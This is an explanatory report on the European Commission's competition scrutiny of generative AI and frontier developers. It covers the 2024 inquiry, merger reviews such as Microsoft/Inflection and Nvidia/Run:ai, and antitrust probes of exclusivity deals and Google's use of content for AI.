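# The European Commission's competition scrutiny of generative AI and frontier developers

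## Why the Commission began examining generative AI, and its legal powers

The European Commission is the European Union's executive body and competition authority. Since January 2024 it has examined whether a few large technology companies could come to control generative AI, software that produces text, images and other content. It has focused on foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses, and on the frontier developers that build the most capable of them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers need chips, data centres and a way to reach users, and much of this belongs to companies that were powerful before generative AI existed. The Commission wants to know whether these companies could use investments, exclusive contracts, cloud capacity (computing power rented over the internet) and default placement on devices to extend their existing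 power into control of generative AI markets.

Margrethe Vestager, competition commissioner until late 2024, opened the inquiry. Her successor, Teresa Ribera, first spoke as commissioner on 9 December 2024, in the *Speech by Executive Vice-President Teresa Ribera in the Annual CRA Brussels Conference* (2024). The Commission's competition department, DG Competition, handles the daily work.

### The three powers

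Merger control lets the Commission examine a deal and block it. The deal must be a concentration, the EU term for a lasting change in who controls a business. Control means the possibility of exercising decisive influence over it through shares, contracts or other means. At least two of the companies must also normally have an EU turnover above €250 million each (Bologa, 2026, *AI Antitrust*), so a start-up with a high price but little revenue falls below the threshold.

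EU antitrust law consists of two treaty bans, one on anticompetitive agreements between companies (Article 101) and one on abuse of a dominant position (Article 102). Dominance alone is legal, so the Commission has to prove abuse, for example that a company made customers take a second product to get the one they wanted.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties in advance on the largest platforms, which the Commission designates as gatekeepers because businesses depend on them to reach users. The duties apply to a gatekeeper's core platform services, a closed list that does not include generative AI. Vestager maintained, however, that the duties cover AI features inside a listed service such as a search engine.

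Antitrust applies to more companies than the other powers do, but a case starts from conduct that has already happened. That delay is a major reason Vestager wanted to start examining generative AI early.

### How the inquiry ran

On 9 January 2024 the Commission invited outside views on competition in generative AI and in virtual worlds (immersive online environments). In its press release, *Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds* (2024), it said it had sent requests for information to several large digital companies and was looking into their agreements with AI developers. It was also checking whether the merger rules might cover Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

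The European Commission's call, *Competition in Virtual Worlds and Generative AI*, contained twelve questions on generative AI. The Commission asked which inputs developers need, what barriers to entry they face, whether open-source systems compete effectively with proprietary ones, and why large companies invest in small developers. It also asked whether EU antitrust concepts would need to change. It received about 120 replies on generative AI by the 11 March deadline. Most came from companies and business representatives, so the replies largely reflect the views of interested parties.

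That same month DG Competition sent formal requests under the antitrust rules to Microsoft, Google, Facebook and TikTok, among others. Vestager named these companies in a workshop speech on 28 June, reposted by IEU Monitoring (2024). Lawyers for Google and for the French developer Mistral AI sat on the same panel that day, according to *European Commission Workshop on Competition in Generative AI*, Vandenborre's summary for the law firm Skadden. The panellists broadly agreed that a developer needs computing power, good data, investment and talent. One observation was that a start-up needs all of these at once, so a shortage of any one can keep it out.

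The staff's findings appeared on 19 September 2024 in a policy brief, *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024). The brief does not bind the Commission, which stated in its announcement that the text does not represent its position (European Commission, *Commission publishes policy brief on competition in generative AI and virtual worlds*, 2024).

### What the staff found

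Respondents described the sector as very dynamic, with many companies of different sizes. Kowalski and colleagues nevertheless identified several bottlenecks, or points in the supply chain that are especially vulnerable to anticompetitive practices.

Pre-training, the phase in which a model learns from a very large body of material, requires large, high-quality datasets. Developers had so far managed with public data, but they faced uncertainty over copyright and a growing need for specialised material. Large companies were signing licences with publishers and news outlets at prices high enough to be a significant barrier for a start-up, unless a large platform was funding it. Synthetic data, which AI models generate, helps but does not fully replace real data.

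The brief reports that at the end of 2023, buyers of Nvidia's H100, then a standard chip for AI work, waited nearly 12 months for delivery. By September 2024 the wait had fallen to three or four months, but each chip still reportedly cost up to $30,000 or $40,000. A developer needs thousands of them to train and operate a foundation model, and at those prices every thousand cost $30 million to $40 million. The shorter wait shows that supply can catch up with demand, but the price is a more lasting obstacle for a company without a rich backer.

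Most small developers therefore rent computing power. Many companies offer it, but Kowalski and colleagues found that cloud capacity also remained very expensive. Several partnerships existed to get around this problem, with a large company supplying a start-up with computing capacity at cost in exchange for access to the start-up's technology and intellectual property. The brief cites press reports that describe Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Mistral AI, and Amazon's with Anthropic, in these terms. Leaving a cloud provider is also hard, because credits and discounts for committed spending reward customers who stay, and software and data do not always move easily between providers.

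The findings on skilled workers are more mixed. Experts are scarce, and some respondents said they could not match the salaries of large companies, especially American ones. But the Commission's staff found no widespread use of non-compete clauses, which stop employees from moving to a rival, and judged the market for AI talent to be dynamic.

Two trends pointed towards easier entry. Developers were building smaller models that run on a phone without an internet connection, which weakens the link between performance and size. Some also released open models, whose weights (the numerical values a model learns in training) anyone can download. However, according to Vandenborre, panellists at the June workshop noted that most of these releases include only the weights. A company can use the weights to adapt the model or build products on it, but they are little help in training its own foundation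 model.

### The case for acting early

In several speeches in 2024, Vestager argued that digital markets can tip, meaning that one company becomes so dominant that rivals can no longer dislodge it. She argued that generative AI has the features that make markets tip, and that once a market has tipped, it is too late for a competition authority to act. Her fullest version of the argument was a speech on 19 February, which the European Commission published as *Making Artificial Intelligence Available to All* (2024).

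In its January call, the European Commission named the usual causes of tipping: network effects, where a service becomes more valuable to each user as others join, and a lack of multi-homing, where people don't use rival services side by side. Vestager told the June workshop that search, e-commerce and social networks were by then almost monopolised. Web 2.0, the wave of social media and online marketplaces of the early 2000s, had at first brought more choice and better services. By her account, the need to act became clear only around 2014.

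The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, disputes how much this history can predict. In its reply to the call, *Comments to the European Commission’s Directorate General for Competition on Virtual Worlds*, ITIF argued that nobody can know which company will lead a new market and that power in one market does not guarantee success in the next. Its example was video rental stores, which streaming companies displaced. ITIF accepted that network effects might well concentrate the market for virtual worlds, but said users could gain from this because developers would have fewer platforms to write for. The dispute is therefore mainly about how long a leading company keeps its lead and how much harm it does in the meantime. The rental stores are weak evidence on that point, because one leader can replace another without the market ever becoming competitive. Vestager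 had raised this possibility in June, when she asked whether AI might lead from one monopoly to the next.

The hardest part of the case is whether generative AI resembles those earlier markets. In February Vestager stressed that the founders of Twitter and Facebook had entered open territory, whereas many of the key companies in AI were incumbents with power in several markets that AI would affect. Models need huge amounts of data, cloud space and chips, and she saw "barriers to entry everywhere". She did not expect a handful of college drop-outs to outperform OpenAI or Google's DeepMind.

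These points support only the conclusion that high entry costs can limit a market to a few large companies, which may still compete hard with one another. The market would tip to a single company only if being ahead helped the leader get further ahead, and Kowalski and colleagues were unsure whether it would. They described a possible feedback loop in which a developer uses its users' corrections, uploaded documents and refined prompts to improve its product, which then attracts more users. Plug-ins, which connect a model to outside services, could have a similar effect, since an assistant with more of them is more attractive. But a developer cannot keep feeding new data into a model after pre-training, because repeating that phase takes too much time and money. The brief reports that respondents and interviewees were uncertain how strong the feedback loops and network effects would be, and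 whether they would amount to barriers.

ITIF went further and saw no evidence of any significant entry barriers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI had built leading models without a social network's user data, and Mistral had done so with fewer than 50 employees. Nvidia faced potential competition from AMD and Intel, and Google designed its own chips. ITIF estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would have cost less than $50 million, based on 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips running for about 2,300 hours at a rental price below a dollar per chip-hour. That is 57.5 million chip-hours, so the estimate holds only if the price was under about 87 cents. It also excludes data, staff and the cost of running the model after training, which the Commission's staff singled out as unusually high for a digital product. Buying the same number of H100s at the prices in the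 brief would have cost between $750 million and $1 billion.

The three start-ups are ITIF's best evidence. They show that a developer can succeed without a store of user data, but they are weaker evidence that it can stay independent of large companies. By Vestager's count, Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, and ITIF itself credits Microsoft's money for GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier breakthrough. Anthropic trained its models on Google's cloud and had a partnership with Amazon. ITIF sees such deals as competition between large companies that helps small ones grow. The AI Now Institute, a research group, and several civil society organisations took the opposite view in their reply to the same call, the *Joint Submission to the European Commission’s Consultation on Competition and Generative AI*. They argued that power in the sector was already highly concentrated after decades of weak enforcement.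 Both readings fit the facts, and which is right depends largely on the terms of each deal, especially whether the start-up remains free to work with others.

In the January call, the Commission warned that entrenched positions are "difficult to address afterwards", and Vestager (2024), in *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI*, added in September that AI markets could reach a tipping point quickly. Speaking in the United States in April, Vestager (2024), in *Speech by Executive Vice President Vestager on technology and politics*, conceded that the EU had probably acted too late on large platforms and was now trying to reverse entrenched harms. She said it had acted early on AI, referring mainly to regulation such as the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, rather than to competition cases. Ribera made a similar point about enforcement in a speech in New York on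 17 September 2026, which the European Commission published in extract. She said that traditional enforcement could sometimes come late in digital markets and that this was why the EU needed rules in advance.

ITIF replied that authorities should act on specific evidence of conduct that harms consumers, and that existing law is enough for that. Panellists at the June workshop warned that too much enforcement could deter large companies from the partnerships on which start-ups depend, and several respondents had asked in writing for rules that come neither too early nor too late. Vestager partly agreed. She regarded the partnerships as generally good for competition, and in February she had considered phasing in control as the market grew, but rejected this only because she doubted that AI would develop as slowly as Web 2.0 had.

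In 2024 the Commission and ITIF disagreed less in practice than their arguments suggest. The Commission was mostly collecting information, and ITIF also wanted competition authorities to build expertise in generative AI. They disagree about whether the Commission should block a deal or order a change based on a forecast. One workshop panellist asked whether AI mergers call for a "balance of harms" test, which would weigh the size of a possible harm as well as its probability. Under such a test, an unlikely but lasting monopoly could justify intervention, and Vestager's argument more or less requires that conclusion.

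### Has the market tipped?

In a 1 December 2026 article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Bologa describes a race that looks quite competitive at first glance, with start-ups and technology giants both working on everything from frontier models to applications. A market that had tipped to one company would not look like this. For models specifically, the doubts staff recorded in 2024 have therefore held up better than the prediction of tipping.

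However, Bologa gives no market shares to support the description. Revenue would be an imperfect guide in any case. Kowalski and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that many models did not yet earn their full commercial return, and suggested counting users, downloads, the amount of text processed or the calls that other software makes to a model. A developer's rank could vary with the measure used.

The markets around the models are less open. Bologa reports that the enormous cost of data centres and advanced chips is raising barriers to entry, that a few platforms dominate distribution, and that switching is costly. Nvidia, which was the biggest maker of AI chips when the Commission's staff wrote their brief, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chips run on its proprietary software, CUDA. The US Department of Justice is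 examining whether the purchase could close off an important distribution channel or tie the developers who use it to Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia has pledged to keep the platform open to other chip makers, and European regulators are scrutinising that pledge.

The deal complicates the hopeful view of open models, which make it easier for companies to build on someone else's work. Ten civil society organisations have told European competition authorities that dependence on a few model developers could give way to dependence on a chip supplier. Their warning concerns what Nvidia might do and is not evidence that it has done it, but the danger can grow even while model developers compete fiercely.

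Vestager's case therefore looks stronger on incumbents than on tipping. Chips, cloud capacity and distribution were concentrated when she spoke, and a company that controls one of them can favour its own AI products whether or not one model comes to dominate the market. Ribera has emphasised the concern about incumbents. In the New York speech, she said a key focus of enforcement since the start of her mandate had been stopping large technology companies from "leveraging their dominance of the past into AI".

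## When an investment or a mass hiring counts as a merger

Merger control is the Commission's main means of stopping an incumbent from moving into AI by taking over a developer. The Commission can review a deal only if the deal brings a lasting change of control and the Commission has jurisdiction. It has jurisdiction if the companies' turnover exceeds the EU thresholds, or if a member state validly refers a deal below those thresholds to the Commission for review.

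### Control and turnover

A majority of votes normally confers control, but no fixed percentage of shares is required. A minority shareholder can also have decisive influence, for example through a veto over the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers. The Commission's 2008 guidance on its merger jurisdiction also describes a route to control that matters for AI, in which a supplier gains control over a customer that depends on it for very important long-term deliveries or credit and has structural links with it, such as a shareholding.

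Turnover means annual sales, which the merger rules assign to where the customer is. Under the main thresholds, the companies must together have a worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have more than €250 million in the EU. An alternative set of thresholds lowers these figures to €2.5 billion and €100 million, but also requires substantial sales in at least three member states.

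Microsoft and Nvidia exceed these figures many times over, but the start-ups they deal with often do not. The purchase price does not count towards the thresholds, so a developer with EU sales of €20 million would stay below even the lower ones if its buyer paid €10 billion for it.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

In January 2024, the Commission began checking Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. The main difficulty was deciding whether Microsoft had control over OpenAI. Microsoft had committed $13 billion since 2019 in return for a claim on the future profits of an OpenAI subsidiary, but it had no seat on the board of the non-profit parent that governed the group.

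On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting Microsoft. Three days later Microsoft said it would hire Altman, and it was ready to hire OpenAI's staff too. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, most of the old board left, and Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the new one.

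These events offer evidence both for and against the view that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive surprised Microsoft, which would have been unlikely if it controlled the company. But Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to leave credible, and that threat helped to reverse the board's decision. Merger law, however, requires lasting power over a company's strategy, and leverage in one crisis is fairly weak evidence of that.

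Vestager said at the June 2024 workshop that the Commission had completed a review and concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. The conclusion was provisional in practice, since the Commission took no formal decision and Vestager said it would keep monitoring the relationship. Microsoft's observer seat let it attend board meetings and see confidential information, but not vote. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, too late to have influenced the Commission's conclusion.

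OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's money and cloud, combined with Microsoft's financial stake, was a better argument that Microsoft had control, because the Commission's 2008 guidance covers that combination. The Commission published no detailed reasoning, so outsiders cannot tell how it weighed this argument. It turned instead to the exclusivity terms between the two companies, which it could examine under antitrust law.

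Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applies a wider test and can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy. It concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had held such influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control, so there was no new merger to review.

In October 2025, OpenAI converted its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft announced that it held about 27% of the new company, worth around $135 billion. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, its stake would have been 32.5%. Microsoft had exchanged an unusual claim on profits for ordinary ownership, but it did not control the board, because the non-profit kept the power to appoint the directors. The Commission does not appear to have reopened the merger question.

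### Microsoft and Mistral AI

On 26 February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral AI that included a €15 million investment, which was to convert into shares in Mistral's next funding round. At Mistral's December 2023 valuation of about €2 billion, €15 million would buy roughly 0.75% of the company.

The criticism was more about politics than the size of the stake. During the final negotiations on the AI Act in late 2023, Mistral and the French government had pressed for lighter rules on foundation models, arguing that Europe needed developers able to compete with the large American companies. Less than three months after negotiators reached a deal on the law, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament suspected that the appeal to European independence had served American interests. Their complaint about lobbying has little bearing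 on whether Microsoft could direct Mistral's strategy.

The Commission said it had received a copy of the agreement and would analyse it, but it opened no merger case. In May 2024 the CMA found that the deal did not qualify for review even under the wider British test. Kowalski and colleagues thought such partnerships could help a small developer enter the market but also make it dependent on its partner. This dependence can arise even when the partner's stake is far too small for merger control, in which case the Commission has to rely on antitrust law.

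### Inflection and the Illumina judgment

Three weeks after the Mistral deal, Microsoft hired two co-founders of Inflection AI, an American start-up with a foundation model and a chatbot called Pi. It also offered jobs to most of the staff and obtained a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property. This was an acqui-hire, in which a company hires most of another's key staff instead of buying the company, often licensing its technology as well.

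In its statement of 18 September 2024, the European Commission (2024) said it regarded Microsoft's agreements with Inflection as a concentration and saw them as a structural change in the market. It reasoned that Microsoft had acquired everything needed to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots. Inflection had announced that it would shift to a different activity, its AI studio business.

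Under the 2008 guidance, a licence without other assets can amount to a concentration only if it is exclusive in at least some territory. Microsoft's licence was non-exclusive, so the Commission had to treat the staff and the licence as a package. Microsoft rejected the Commission's conclusion. Its spokesperson told Reuters that hiring talent promotes competition and should not be treated as a merger (Foo, 2024, *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says*). That is a good argument about ordinary recruitment, but it is much less convincing when most of a 70-person team moves together and the old employer changes its business.

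Inflection's turnover was below the EU thresholds, and nobody had notified its deal with Microsoft in any member state. In July 2024 the Commission invited member states to refer the deal under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which allows referrals of deals that affect trade between member states and threaten competition in the state making the request. Seven member states referred it. The Dutch competition authority's statement, *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, mentions concerns that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative new entrant. Its chairman, Martijn Snoep, said it remained to be seen whether consumers and businesses would suffer.

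On 3 September the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests, by Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines. The Commission had reviewed the deal at the request of member states that could not have reviewed it themselves. The Court found that the Commission had no jurisdiction and overturned its policy of accepting such requests, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Summary of Key Developments* (2024). The Court was concerned with legal certainty, because companies rely on the thresholds to tell whether they need clearance. According to Foo, it also held that the Commission could not encourage national authorities to make such requests.

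The law firm Crowell's *One Year After Illumina/Grail* notes one exception, which is that a member state with no merger regime can still refer a deal. The Netherlands has a regime, but the Inflection deal fell below its thresholds, and the Dutch authority, ACM, had no power to review smaller deals. The Netherlands and the other six states withdrew their requests, and the Commission closed the procedure one day before its deadline for deciding on them.

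The Commission therefore never assessed whether the deal harmed competition, and no court tested its view that an acqui-hire can be a concentration. The CMA opened an inquiry into the deal on 16 July 2024 and cleared it on 4 September, according to its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). An EU review might well have cleared it too.

### Nvidia and Run:ai

Within a month of the Illumina judgment, Italy had found another way to bring a small AI company before the Commission. Nvidia was buying Run:ai, an Israeli start-up, for $700 million (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). Run:ai had negligible revenue. Its software helps companies divide AI work among large numbers of GPUs, the chips that Nvidia sells to data centres.

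Italy's competition authority has a call-in power, which lets it review mergers below its ordinary thresholds. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, it can use this power only if the companies meet one of Italy's two turnover thresholds or have a combined worldwide turnover of at least €5 billion, and if it sees a concrete risk to competition. Nvidia's turnover alone met the financial condition. After a call-in, the companies have 30 days to notify the deal or face fines, according to a commentary published by Wolters Kluwer.

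Italy called in the purchase and asked the Commission on 30 September 2024 to review it. The Commission agreed on 31 October, and Nvidia notified the deal on 15 November. The Commission then had 25 working days to clear the deal or open an in-depth investigation. It cleared the purchase without conditions on 20 December, at the end of that period.

The European Commission (2024) said that Nvidia was likely dominant in the worldwide market for data-centre GPUs. Nvidia and Run:ai did not compete, but their products had to work together. The Commission therefore examined whether Nvidia could make its chips work badly with rival software, or Run:ai's software work badly with rival chips.

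The Commission found that Nvidia would have neither the technical ability nor the incentive to shut out rival software, because tools that ensure compatibility were available and widely used. Run:ai's competitors confirmed this, which carries some weight because they had the most to lose. Run:ai's small position in the market protected rival chip makers, whose customers could choose other software with similar features or write their own.

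Civil society groups had asked on 10 December for an in-depth investigation. In *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition*, the Open Markets Institute expressed deep regret at the clearance and pointed to the growing concentration of power across the AI supply chain. The Commission accepted much of the premise when it described Nvidia as probably dominant. But it can block a merger only if the deal itself would significantly impede competition, and its findings on compatibility gave it little basis for concluding that this one would.

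Nvidia nevertheless went to the General Court, the EU's lower court, in January 2025. It is challenging the Commission's acceptance of the referral, not the clearance. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 10 January 2025* (2025) summarises its two arguments. Nvidia argues that Italy's call-in power is loosely defined and discretionary, and that a referral based on it breaches the Illumina judgment and the principle of legal certainty. It also says Italy missed the Article 22 deadline for requesting a referral, which is 15 working days from notification or, where no notification is required, from the day the member state learns of the deal.

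The court heard the case on 11 and 12 March 2026 (MLex, *Nvidia fighting EU Commission review of Run:ai deal at court this week*, 2026). Judges asked why Nvidia had not contested the call-in before Italian courts (Boyce, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*, 2026). The question matters because the Illumina judgment requires the referring state to have jurisdiction under its own law. If the call-in was valid under Italian law, the Commission can argue that this requirement was met. The court had not ruled by June 2026 and appears not to have ruled since.

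### Call-in powers and legal certainty

After the Illumina judgment, the Commission shifted to encouraging referrals from states with call-in powers, according to the law firm Weil. Boyce reported that Geoffrey Gray, a member of Ireland's competition authority, told a conference in June 2026 that nine EU countries had such powers and another 12 were due to get them.

The Dutch competition authority, ACM, wants a call-in power for the Netherlands. It argues that a dominant company can do harm by buying a small but rising competitor, and that an authority cannot tell from turnover which small companies matter. In its view, requiring companies to notify every small deal would be wasteful, and a call-in power would let it pick out those that look problematic. With this power, ACM could also refer deals with effects across Europe to the Commission.

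Nvidia objects that a company cannot know in advance whether an authority will pick its deal for review. Gray argued at the conference that call-in powers are good for business, because Ireland and other countries introduced them while raising their ordinary thresholds. Ireland had reviewed about 100 mergers the year before, and Gray expected the new thresholds to cut that number by about half. Apart from Italy, nearly all of the nine countries with these powers had called in only one merger each.

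These figures show that the burden on business as a whole is small. A large technology company buying an AI start-up has less reason to be reassured, because authorities are most likely to call in that kind of deal. Clear criteria and short deadlines would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it, because the power to call in deals is useful only if the authority keeps some discretion.

Germany supplements its turnover test with a more predictable threshold based on the price of a deal. It can review purchases worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations in the country. In November 2024, the German authority agreed that the Inflection deal was a concentration but found that Inflection's operations in Germany had been too small for it to review the deal. A price threshold can therefore also miss important start-ups. Authorities can fall back on antitrust law, since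 the Court of Justice ruled in Towercast (2023) that they can examine a dominant company's purchase of a rival as a possible abuse. They can do so only after the deal, when the two businesses are harder to separate.

National authorities would keep their call-in powers even if Nvidia won. Gray warned that several authorities would then review the same deal at different times, which he called a "huge headache". Companies might face more uncertainty than they do under the system Nvidia is challenging.

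### The new merger guidelines

The Commission adopted new merger guidelines on 7 December 2026. They apply to deals that companies notify after 1 January 2027, according to Sky TG24's *Ue, adottate le linee guida su fusioni e acquisizioni* (2026). They do not change the rules on control, turnover or referrals. The European Commission (2026) explains on its page about the April draft that the guidelines concern how it assesses a merger's effect on competition under the existing Merger Regulation. Ribera said in Agence Europe's *European Commission to submit revised merger control guidelines for consultation* (2026), "We don't change the regulation, but we evolve in the way we read it."

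The changes matter once a deal is before the Commission, and they could make AI deals either harder or easier to clear. The European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft of new Merger Guidelines* (2026) presents a draft with guidance on killer acquisitions, in which a large company buys a small one and ends a product that might have competed with its own. The draft also contained an "Innovation Shield" for unproblematic mergers involving small innovative companies. Sky TG24 reports that the shield is in the final text too, and Europa Press' *Bruselas relajará en enero las reglas sobre fusiones* (2026) describes the guidelines as a relaxation meant to help create "European champions". The Commission was already clearing more than 99% of the mergers it decided on, about 95% of them without conditions. The treatment of AI start-up purchases will depend largely on whether a deal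 can count as unproblematic when the buyer is dominant in a neighbouring market, as Nvidia probably was in the Run:ai case.

Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face could test both the guidelines and the limits on jurisdiction. Hugging Face has French founders and half of its employees in Paris, according to Ossowski's *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* (2026), but neither these ties nor the price of almost $13 billion gives the Commission jurisdiction. If Hugging Face's sales in the EU are below the thresholds, the Commission will need a referral from a member state that can review the deal under its own law. If that state has to rely on a call-in power, the referral would be open to the same challenge that Nvidia has brought over Run:ai.

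## Exclusive contracts and blocked access under antitrust law

Antitrust law can apply without an acquisition, for example to a cloud contract, a licence or a change to an app's terms of service. Companies must normally wait for clearance before they complete a merger, but conduct under antitrust investigation usually continues until the Commission has proved it illegal.

### The two bans

Article 101 bans agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition, even if none of the companies is dominant. It makes an exception for agreements that improve products or technology, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave some competition in place. The Commission has also exempted some categories of agreement in advance. A contract between a supplier and a customer generally qualifies if neither has more than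 30% of its market and the contract contains none of the most serious restrictions.

Article 102 applies only to dominant companies. The Court of Justice defined dominance in United Brands (1978) as economic strength that lets a company prevent effective competition by behaving, to an appreciable extent, independently of its competitors, customers and consumers. The Commission usually looks at market share first. A lasting share of 50% or more normally points to dominance, and a smaller share can be enough if rivals are weak and entry is difficult.

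Many abuse cases concern foreclosure, which means making it hard or impossible for rivals to obtain inputs or reach customers. A cloud provider could foreclose a rival developer by refusing to supply it with computing power, and a messaging app could do so by removing the rival's chatbot. The rival's competitive position must have weakened for some reason other than having a worse product, but the rival doesn't have to go out of business.

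### Defining a market for AI

The Commission must decide which products compete with each other before it can calculate a market share. Authorities often ask whether customers would switch if the price rose by 5 to 10%, but this test makes little sense for a free chatbot.

In their 2024 policy brief, Kowalski and colleagues hypothesised, as a starting point, that developers might buy their inputs in separate markets for training data, cloud capacity, data-centre services and engineers. Each of these could divide further, for instance by type of chip. There might also be separate markets for consumer and business models, for general and specialised models, and for cloud-based and on-device models.

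How the market is defined could decide a case, because a small model installed on millions of phones might dominate a market for on-device models but have only a small share of a market for all foundation models. Market shares can also understate the power of a company with an ecosystem of connected products through which it can steer users towards its own AI. The Commission's staff therefore wanted to look at switching costs and whether people use rival services side by side.

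In the two formal cases it opened in December 2025, the Commission does not have to prove that anyone dominates an AI market, because the alleged power comes from the much older markets of search, online video and messaging. It must still show harm in an AI market.

### Theories of harm and efficiencies

A theory of harm is an account of how a company's conduct would damage competition. Kowalski and colleagues described five for generative AI, and gave the most examples for one of them, control of inputs. A large company might reserve its AI computing capacity for one favoured developer, or buy exclusive rights to the best data in a specialised field so that nobody else could train a model for it. A dominant AI company might also hire nearly all of a rival's experts, and such an acqui-hire could itself be an abuse.

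The theory about distribution follows the Commission's earlier cases against Google more closely. A large company might display its own model above competing ones in its marketplace, or tie a model to another product, such as a search engine, so that users have to take both. The Commission objected to favourable display in its Google Shopping case and to tying in Google Android.

The staff also warned that competitors could use a partnership to exchange sensitive information or compete less hard. A company that supplies its own rivals could set prices that leave them no profit, which lawyers call a margin squeeze. The last concern was killer acquisitions, which mainly fall under merger control.

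The staff would weigh efficiencies against these harms. A partnership may produce technology that neither company could have developed alone, spread expertise, or reduce costs when an input is scarce. According to the brief, investments in small developers may be good for competition when they grant no exclusive rights. However, an investment is sometimes worthwhile only with exclusivity. A cloud company may not build a supercomputer for a start-up that could take its business elsewhere a year later. The Commission would then have to ask whether a shorter or narrower exclusive term would have secured the same investment.

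### Microsoft's exclusivity with OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI announced an exclusive computing partnership in 2019. After the merger review, Vestager said in June 2024 that the Commission had further questions about whether certain exclusivity clauses could harm competitors.

She did not identify the clauses, but the partnership raised two obvious concerns. First, OpenAI had to use Microsoft's cloud, Azure, which deprived other cloud providers of a very large customer. Second, Microsoft was the only large cloud provider that could sell access to OpenAI's leading models, which gave businesses that wanted those models a reason to choose Azure. The second concern is more serious if OpenAI's models are far better than the alternatives. By 2024 Amazon and Google could offer their cloud customers Anthropic's models, which weakened the argument that the two companies lacked an essential input.

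The Commission does not appear to have opened a formal case or announced that it had closed the matter. Microsoft and OpenAI loosened the terms themselves. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal, and in October it gave up that right too. OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services, and the October agreement kept OpenAI's models for software developers exclusive to Azure. Nothing public shows that the Commission's questions prompted these changes, and OpenAI's need for enormous amounts of computing power was enough reason to want more suppliers.

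### Gemini Nano on Samsung phones

Samsung agreed to build Gemini Nano, a small Google model that runs on the device, into its Galaxy S24 phones. PYMNTS's *European Commission Asking Competitors About Effects of Google-Samsung AI Deal* relays a Reuters report from July 2024 that the Commission was asking other companies whether the deal limited the number of rival AI systems on the phones. According to BTW Media, the Commission also asked whether pre-installation could make it harder for Gemini Nano to work with other chatbots and apps on the phones, and whether Samsung had turned down companies that wanted their chatbots installed.

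An agreement to install Google's model on Samsung devices does not by itself foreclose competing models, and Samsung may simply have preferred Google's. The Commission would have a stronger case if the contract prevented Samsung from adding a competing model, or if Google used its power over Android to obtain the placement. An on-device model may also be harder for users to replace than a pre-installed browser.

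The staff confirmed in September 2024 that they were still examining the agreements, but the Commission does not appear to have announced an outcome. In July 2026, it issued binding measures under the DMA to give competing AI services equal access to features on Android devices (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). Equal access could help a rival whose app is already on the phone, but it does not settle whether a pre-installation contract is lawful.

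### Google's use of publishers' and YouTube content

On 9 December 2025 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google had abused a dominant position in how it obtains content for AI. *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google* sets out separate concerns about web publishers and YouTube.

The Commission's concerns about publishers involve AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's ordinary search results, and AI Mode, which answers queries like a chatbot. The Commission suspects that Google uses publishers' articles for these features without appropriate payment, and that publishers cannot refuse without losing access to Google Search. Many publishers depend on Search for readers, so the option to leave it altogether is of little use to them. The summaries may also replace visits to the sites whose articles Google used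 to generate them.

People who upload videos to YouTube must let Google use their data for purposes that include training AI models, and Google pays them nothing for it. YouTube's rules bar rival developers from training on the same videos. Google may therefore be imposing unfair terms on creators and denying its competitors training data. Paying creators would not give competitors access, and opening YouTube to every developer could make things worse for creators who object to AI training.

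Google said the case could stifle innovation in a market "more competitive than ever" (Fortune, 2025). The market for AI models may well be that competitive, but the publishers' complaint is based on their dependence on search, where Google has far less competition.

In June 2026 Google announced that publishers would be able to opt out of its AI search features, on the same day the British competition authority ordered it to offer that choice in the UK. Google plans to offer the opt-out worldwide and proposes that using it should not affect a site's search ranking. In July the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they would use the opt-out and what would influence their decision, according to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). The answers could determine how the case ends.

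If the opt-out works as promised, it would address the complaint that publishers cannot refuse the use of their content. It would not make Google pay publishers who stay in, and it does not cover the YouTube allegations. A publisher might also hesitate to opt out on its own, since Google could summarise a competitor's article on the same subject instead.

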